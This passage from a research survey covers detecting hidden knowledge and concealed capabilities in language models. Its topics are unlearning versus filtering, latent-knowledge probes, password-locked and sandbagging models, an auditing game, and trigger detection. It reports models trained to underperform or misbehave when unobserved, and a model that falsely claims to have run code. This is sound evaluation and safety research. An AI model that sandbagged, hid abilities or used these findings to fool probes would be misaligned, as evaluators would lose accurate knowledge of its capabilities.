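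O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood this training more than ten times longer than models protected by circuit breaking and similar methods. They report that a few hundred steps or fewer usually undo such protections. If unlearning had erased the knowledge, we would expect unlearned models to be about as hard to retrain as filtered ones.

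The result was even clearer when the training data was unrelated to the removed subject. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text gave the filtered models no more knowledge of that subject, but it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. As in the small networks of Kodama and colleagues, unrelated data can restore suppressed knowledge but can't supply knowledge the model never learned.

The filtered models also show that some apparent recovery is only better test-taking. Choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. When O'Brien and colleagues disturbed the hidden states of filtered models to bring out correct answers, scores rose surprisingly far on multiple-choice questions but not when the models judged each answer separately. Training filtered models on deliberately false biology texts often raised their scores too. Part of the recovery that Deeb and Roger measured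 on WMDP could have the same cause, but they also recovered facts about historical dates, where the questions offer fewer such clues.

Filtering removes facts but not the ability to use them. The filtered models answered questions well when given a passage that contained the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence or combination of defences worked when a model was both fine-tuned and given such a passage.

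O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers can test readers and recognition tests on filtered models that never learned the target knowledge. A trained reader's accuracy on a filtered model would show how much of the answer comes from the reader itself, from general knowledge or from clues in the question.

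## Finding hidden capabilities and knowledge a model does not report

Researchers who test unlearning know which facts they tried to remove, but people evaluating a new model usually have no list of what to look for. The model may contain knowledge that they can't check, or have abilities that don't appear when they prompt for them.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the difficulty with an imaginary vault. An AI system guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each possible series of actions and carrying out the series whose predicted video looks best to people. Some series might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the model must represent the tampering somewhere, but the video doesn't show it. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the model to report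 such facts when its overseers can't verify them.

An obvious approach is to train a second output, called a reporter, on the model's internal states. People label simple cases in which they can tell whether the diamond is still there, and the reporter then answers for the complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues point out that two different reporters would fit those labels perfectly. A direct translator reports what the model's internal states represent about the diamond, while a human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video misleads people. If some of the labels are mistaken, the human simulator fits them better because it reproduces the mistakes.

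A linear probe is a very simple reporter and has the same problem. Fine-tuning often preserves representations, which helps because a probe can't read information that is no longer there. But refitting a probe requires labels, and nobody has labels for the questions that matter most here. The probe has to learn from cases that people can judge and still work on cases they can't. Testing it on held-out cases that people can judge doesn't show whether it will work on the others.

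### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a version of the problem in which they could check the answers. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with Bob's name accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models.

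They fitted linear probes to Alice's prompts and applied them unchanged to Bob's. This resembles transferring a fixed probe between models, except that the context changes and the weights stay the same. The correct answer and the model's output coincide on Alice's prompts, so a probe could learn to track either, but they differ on Bob's. On Bob's prompts, probes in the middle layers usually still tracked the correct answer, while those in later layers sometimes tracked the output.

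To score a probe, Mallen and colleagues placed its AUC between a floor and a ceiling:

gap recovered = (AUC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor comes from a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers, and the ceiling from a probe trained on correct labels for Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. The hardest test used probes fitted only to the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. There, the best method recovered about 75% of the gap, with an AUC of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

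A new probe trained on the correct labels for Bob's prompts recovered 98%. Nearly all the information was therefore present, and most of the shortfall in the hardest test came from the earlier probe's failure to generalise. An evaluator without those labels could not have measured that shortfall.

Methods that need no labels did worse. One of them, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. It recovered 54% of the gap when fitted to Alice's easy prompts but only 15% when fitted to all the prompts, even though its supposed advantage was that it could use unlabelled data. Mallen and colleagues had more success flagging suspicious answers than correcting them. They recorded every layer's probe outputs on Alice's easy prompts and measured how unusual the pattern was on hard prompts. With the best probes, this distinguished Bob's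 prompts from Alice's with an AUC of 0.95.

Quirky models are easier to probe than the vault system would be. Their fine-tuning rewarded correct answers for Alice, which may have made the truth more prominent in the hidden states. Bob's errors also follow simple rules rather than the beliefs of a person misled by the evidence, so the experiment doesn't test whether a probe would become a human simulator.

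### Facts that a model ranks correctly but does not state

Gekhman and colleagues looked for unreported knowledge in three ordinary instruction-tuned models that nobody had trained to err. They define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a method of scoring candidate answers:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

If a question has two correct and three incorrect candidate answers, there are six pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and a method that scores the correct answer higher in five of them has K = 0.83. External methods use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal method is a linear probe on the model's hidden state for the question and answer. A model has hidden knowledge if the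 internal method has a clearly higher average K than every external method.

The probe outperformed all the external methods in all three models, by a relative average of 40%, equivalent to raising K from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma-2-9B but only 14% for Llama-3-8B. When Gekhman and colleagues sampled many answers and kept the one the probe ranked highest, the models answered 12% more questions correctly than with their single most likely answers. They could have gained another 40% if the correct answer had always been among the samples.

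Some of the gap may exist because the probe was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions about the same four relations, such as the author of a book, while the external methods received no training. The labels could have taught the probe what correct answers to such questions tend to look like. A fairer comparison would fine-tune the model on the same questions and then use its probability of replying "True". The definition also requires the probe to beat every possible external method, but the study could try only a few.

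### Password-locked models

Probes suit questions with checkable answers, but many abilities, such as writing a program, consist of long sequences of steps. Evaluators usually test for these by prompting or fine-tuning the model to get its best performance. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether fine-tuning would reveal a deliberately hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to give a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Because the models performed well with the password, they were known to have the ability. The team then tried to restore that performance without the password.

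A single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions on general knowledge needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise. The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When they came from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that model but fell well short of its own hidden ability on several tasks. An evaluator may therefore underestimate a model if the demonstrations are worse than its hidden ability.

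The demonstrations can't have taught all of the recovered ability, because training on one area of mathematics restored performance in the others, usually even when each area had its own password. The recovery of facts left out of retraining is similar evidence. The locks also seem to have been fragile. On two of the four main tasks, accuracy rose slightly even when Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on answers from the weak model it already imitated.

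Reinforcement learning (RL), which needs only a way to check answers, was less reliable because it can reinforce only what the model already does occasionally. It recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining bugs, provided the model being imitated was good enough. It did worse on mathematics, where the imitated model was very bad, and it failed when the locked model produced random tokens. One RL method sampled 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, so a locked model that solved one problem in 10,000 would at first produce a correct answer to reinforce only about once every 16 rounds.

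Fine-tuning tends to make shallow changes, so a lock added by fine-tuning might be unusually easy to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with small transformers that applied sequences of simple functions to numbers. Models locked from the start of training took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked afterwards, though still only a few. A lock present throughout a large model's pretraining might be harder still to remove, but they lacked the computing power to test one.

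### An audit of five models

Sandbagging means concealing an ability during an evaluation. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) reported a blind test of whether evaluators could detect it. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they received a password. A blue team had to identify the sandbagging models, first without training the models and then with training allowed. To win, it had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for each sandbagging model and at 50% or less for each benign one.

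| Model | What the red team had made | Blue team's confidence in sandbagging, no training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforms on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperforms on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign copy of a small model | 95% | 95% |

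The blue team judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. The rules gave the team a reason to exaggerate its confidence, so its percentages are not careful estimates. In the first phase, it relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a model that really was weaker, and many prompts improved benign models as much as they improved Cedar.

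In the second phase, the team fine-tuned models for many passes on a single correct solution to a task and kept the version that scored best. This fully restored Cedar's performance, and Cedar did better on every task than it had with the password. The team ran out of time before trying the method on Oak's hacking tasks. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

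The same training also improved benign models. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, which kept the blue team convinced that it was sandbagging. A small reference model known to be benign gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Most models rose to nearly 100% in noughts and crosses, but they learned this from the demonstration, which contained a winning sequence of moves against a computer opponent that always played the same way. Keeping the best-scoring version of each model also inflates every gain. Even for a sandbagging model, the gain doesn't measure how much ability it was concealing. Oak gained 35 points from training but only 13 from its password.

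Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend using such training to remove possible sandbagging, but not relying on it to detect sandbagging. An evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be can use the higher score regardless of why it rose. But the training has to cover the right task. Fine-tuning Cedar on a science question raised its score on hacking tasks by 17 points, whereas training Oak on other tasks barely changed its hacking score.

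The blue team also fitted linear probes for deception to the models' hidden states. The inputs were ready-made true and false statements, preceded by an instruction to play an honest or a dishonest character. The probes gave Cedar high scores across many tasks. Analysis after the game showed that these scores fell when Cedar received its password, even among answers of equal correctness, so the probes were probably detecting something about the concealment itself. But they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the final-layer probe on Oak gave no useful signal. The team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them, so it cleared Cedar.

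Adding random noise to a model's weights can also restore suppressed performance, but it poorly distinguished tasks where a model was sandbagging from tasks where it wasn't. The best score under noise averaged 1.09 times the normal score on the sandbagged tasks and 1.04 times on the others. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, tried a more targeted disturbance on four models prompted to underperform. They measured which attention heads varied together across questions, then switched off the heads that had lost the most connections to their usual group. This recovered more accuracy than switching off random heads did on average, and lowered accuracy under honest prompts by at most 1.25 points. However, they chose the heads by comparing sandbagging with honest behaviour, and an auditor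 can't be sure of having an honest sample.

### Reading a secret from activations

Some experiments test whether a particular piece of hidden information can be recovered. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a "Taboo" model to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, so the model had to infer it from the hints it was learning to give. They recovered the word with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an earlier hidden state to see which words that state makes most likely, and with sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into a few learned features. Methods that used only the model's answers also worked, so the experiment shows that the secret can be read from the model's internal states,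 but not that an auditor would need to examine them.

Other methods train a second language model to answer questions about a model's hidden state. Part of the answer may come from the second model rather than the hidden state, as with the readers for unlearned models. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains an additional persona inside the model being studied to report on it.

In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) compared trained methods for interpreting hidden states with one that needs no training. They stored 26 million hidden states from about 3,900 documents, each with its surrounding text. An off-the-shelf language model looks up the stored states closest to the hidden state under study, proposes what they have in common, removes the corresponding direction and searches again. This method outperformed a sparse autoencoder and a trained reader at recovering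 secrets from fine-tuned models and at finding, detecting and steering concepts. Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that the trained methods don't yet extract much beyond what a search of their training data would find. The search also returns passages and directions that people can inspect to check the language model's interpretation.

### How visible are planted secrets?

Most of these results come from models that researchers fine-tuned to hide one thing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, argue that such models may be poor stand-ins for models whose hidden behaviour arose in ordinary training. They compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals on web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens they computed the average difference between the hidden states:

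δ = mean(h_fine-tuned − h_original)

Adding a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's states made it write text that resembled its training data. Given these readings and five prompts for each pair of models, a language model identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. A language model without the readings did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues attribute the effect to overfitting. All the training examples share a theme, so the model can reduce its error by representing that theme on every input. Removing the component along δ made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tested, and better on ordinary web text in two of them. Mixing one unrelated text into every ten training examples weakened the traces substantially, though one small model also learned the intended facts less well. Ordinary chat training left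 few or no traces.

The objection applies most directly to the Taboo models, which were among the 33. It applies less clearly to the audit, because the method requires comparing a model with its original, which the blue team was not allowed to do. The deception probes also worked on Cedar, which the red team had trained on fairly varied data, and failed on Oak, which it had trained on imitation hacking tasks. We would expect the opposite if narrow training had made the probes succeed. Gekhman and colleagues avoid the problem because they planted nothing in their models. For password-locked models, Greenblatt and colleagues raise a related worry that training the model to perform well with the password may make the ability unusually prominent and thus easier to unlock.

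### How quickly a model learns a suspected behaviour

If a model already has a hidden tendency, it should learn to show that tendency openly faster than a model without it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use this as a test. They fine-tune a model on open examples of the suspected behaviour while updating only a random fraction p of the trainable weights, then calculate

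R = (strength of the behaviour after training a fraction p) / (strength after training all of them)

Almost any model learns the behaviour when all its weights are trained, which hides the difference between models. If too few weights are trained, no model learns it. Training between 3% and 25% of the weights was usually most useful.

In the first experiment, five models misbehaved only when the system prompt suggested that nobody would review the answer. One, for example, left out obvious risks. Each had a control model without the behaviour. None of ten prompting attacks distinguished the models from their controls, but with 5% of the weights trainable, every model with a hidden behaviour learned to show it faster than its control did. This is a relearning test in which the control never learned the behaviour, applied to a tendency instead of a body of knowledge.

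The test also worked on behaviours that nobody had planted, which partly answers the objection about narrow fine-tuning. An earlier search through many prompts found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code it hadn't run, but found no prompts that made it respond angrily or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights trainable, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. This comparison is less clean than the one with matched controls, because safety training probably opposes anger and drug advice more strongly, which would slow learning even if the model had some tendency towards them. Kane and colleagues haven't yet compared their test with other methods in a realistic audit.

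An auditor has to suspect a behaviour before running this test. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, propose a method that requires no suspicion. They take a second model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's hidden states on around 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to set off a rare hidden behaviour, so the copy shouldn't learn it. They then score each new prompt by how far the two models' states disagree, summed over the layers:

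score = Σ (1 − cosine between the copy's state and the suspect's state)

One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Prompts that triggered this behaviour scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones. For three other behaviours that Haselhorst and colleagues trained into models, the gap was 7 to 10 standard deviations. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger is more likely to come across prompts that only resemble it, and these scored just 0.5 to 3.7 standard deviations above ordinary prompts across the four models. The researchers also added some groups of these similar prompts to the test set by hand. A high score shows only that the suspect processes a prompt in a way the copy didn't learn, which could also happen with a harmless subject missing from the ordinary prompts.

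### What an evaluator may infer

A positive probe result is good evidence that a model's hidden states contain the information, provided the probe beats a classifier that sees only the text and works on cases unlike its training data. It isn't evidence that the model is concealing anything, since Gekhman and colleagues found unreported facts in models with no reason to hide them. If the probe is meant to detect deception, the evaluator also needs scores from benign models with similar speech patterns, or they will mistake a quirk like Baobab's for a lie.

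A negative probe result means little until the same probe has succeeded on a comparable case where the evaluator knows the answer. The blue team tested its probes by instructing each model to sandbag and checking whether the probe's score rose. Oak's score didn't, so the team rightly ignored that probe instead of treating its low scores as reassurance. Even a probe that passed this check could still have missed a different kind of concealment. In the concealed-information test, too, a model trained to hide its answers looked as if it had never known them.

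Fast relearning is weak evidence that a model was sandbagging, even when the model clearly relearns faster than a control that never had the capability. Suppose one model in ten sandbags, and a single demonstration raises the scores of 90% of sandbagging models and 30% of benign ones by at least ten points. Among 100 models, 9 sandbagging and 27 benign ones would gain that much, so a model with such a gain has only a 25% chance of being a sandbagger. The evaluator can still conclude that the original score was too low.

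Slow relearning is evidence that a model lacks an ability if the same procedure quickly restores that ability in a password-locked model of similar size. Without that comparison, relearning could also be slow because the demonstrations are poor, the training covers the wrong task, or the ability is locked more strongly than fine-tuning usually locks it. These explanations are hardest to rule out when the ability exceeds the evaluators' own, because nobody can then write good demonstrations, and reinforcement learning has no successful attempts to reward if the model never succeeds during the test.
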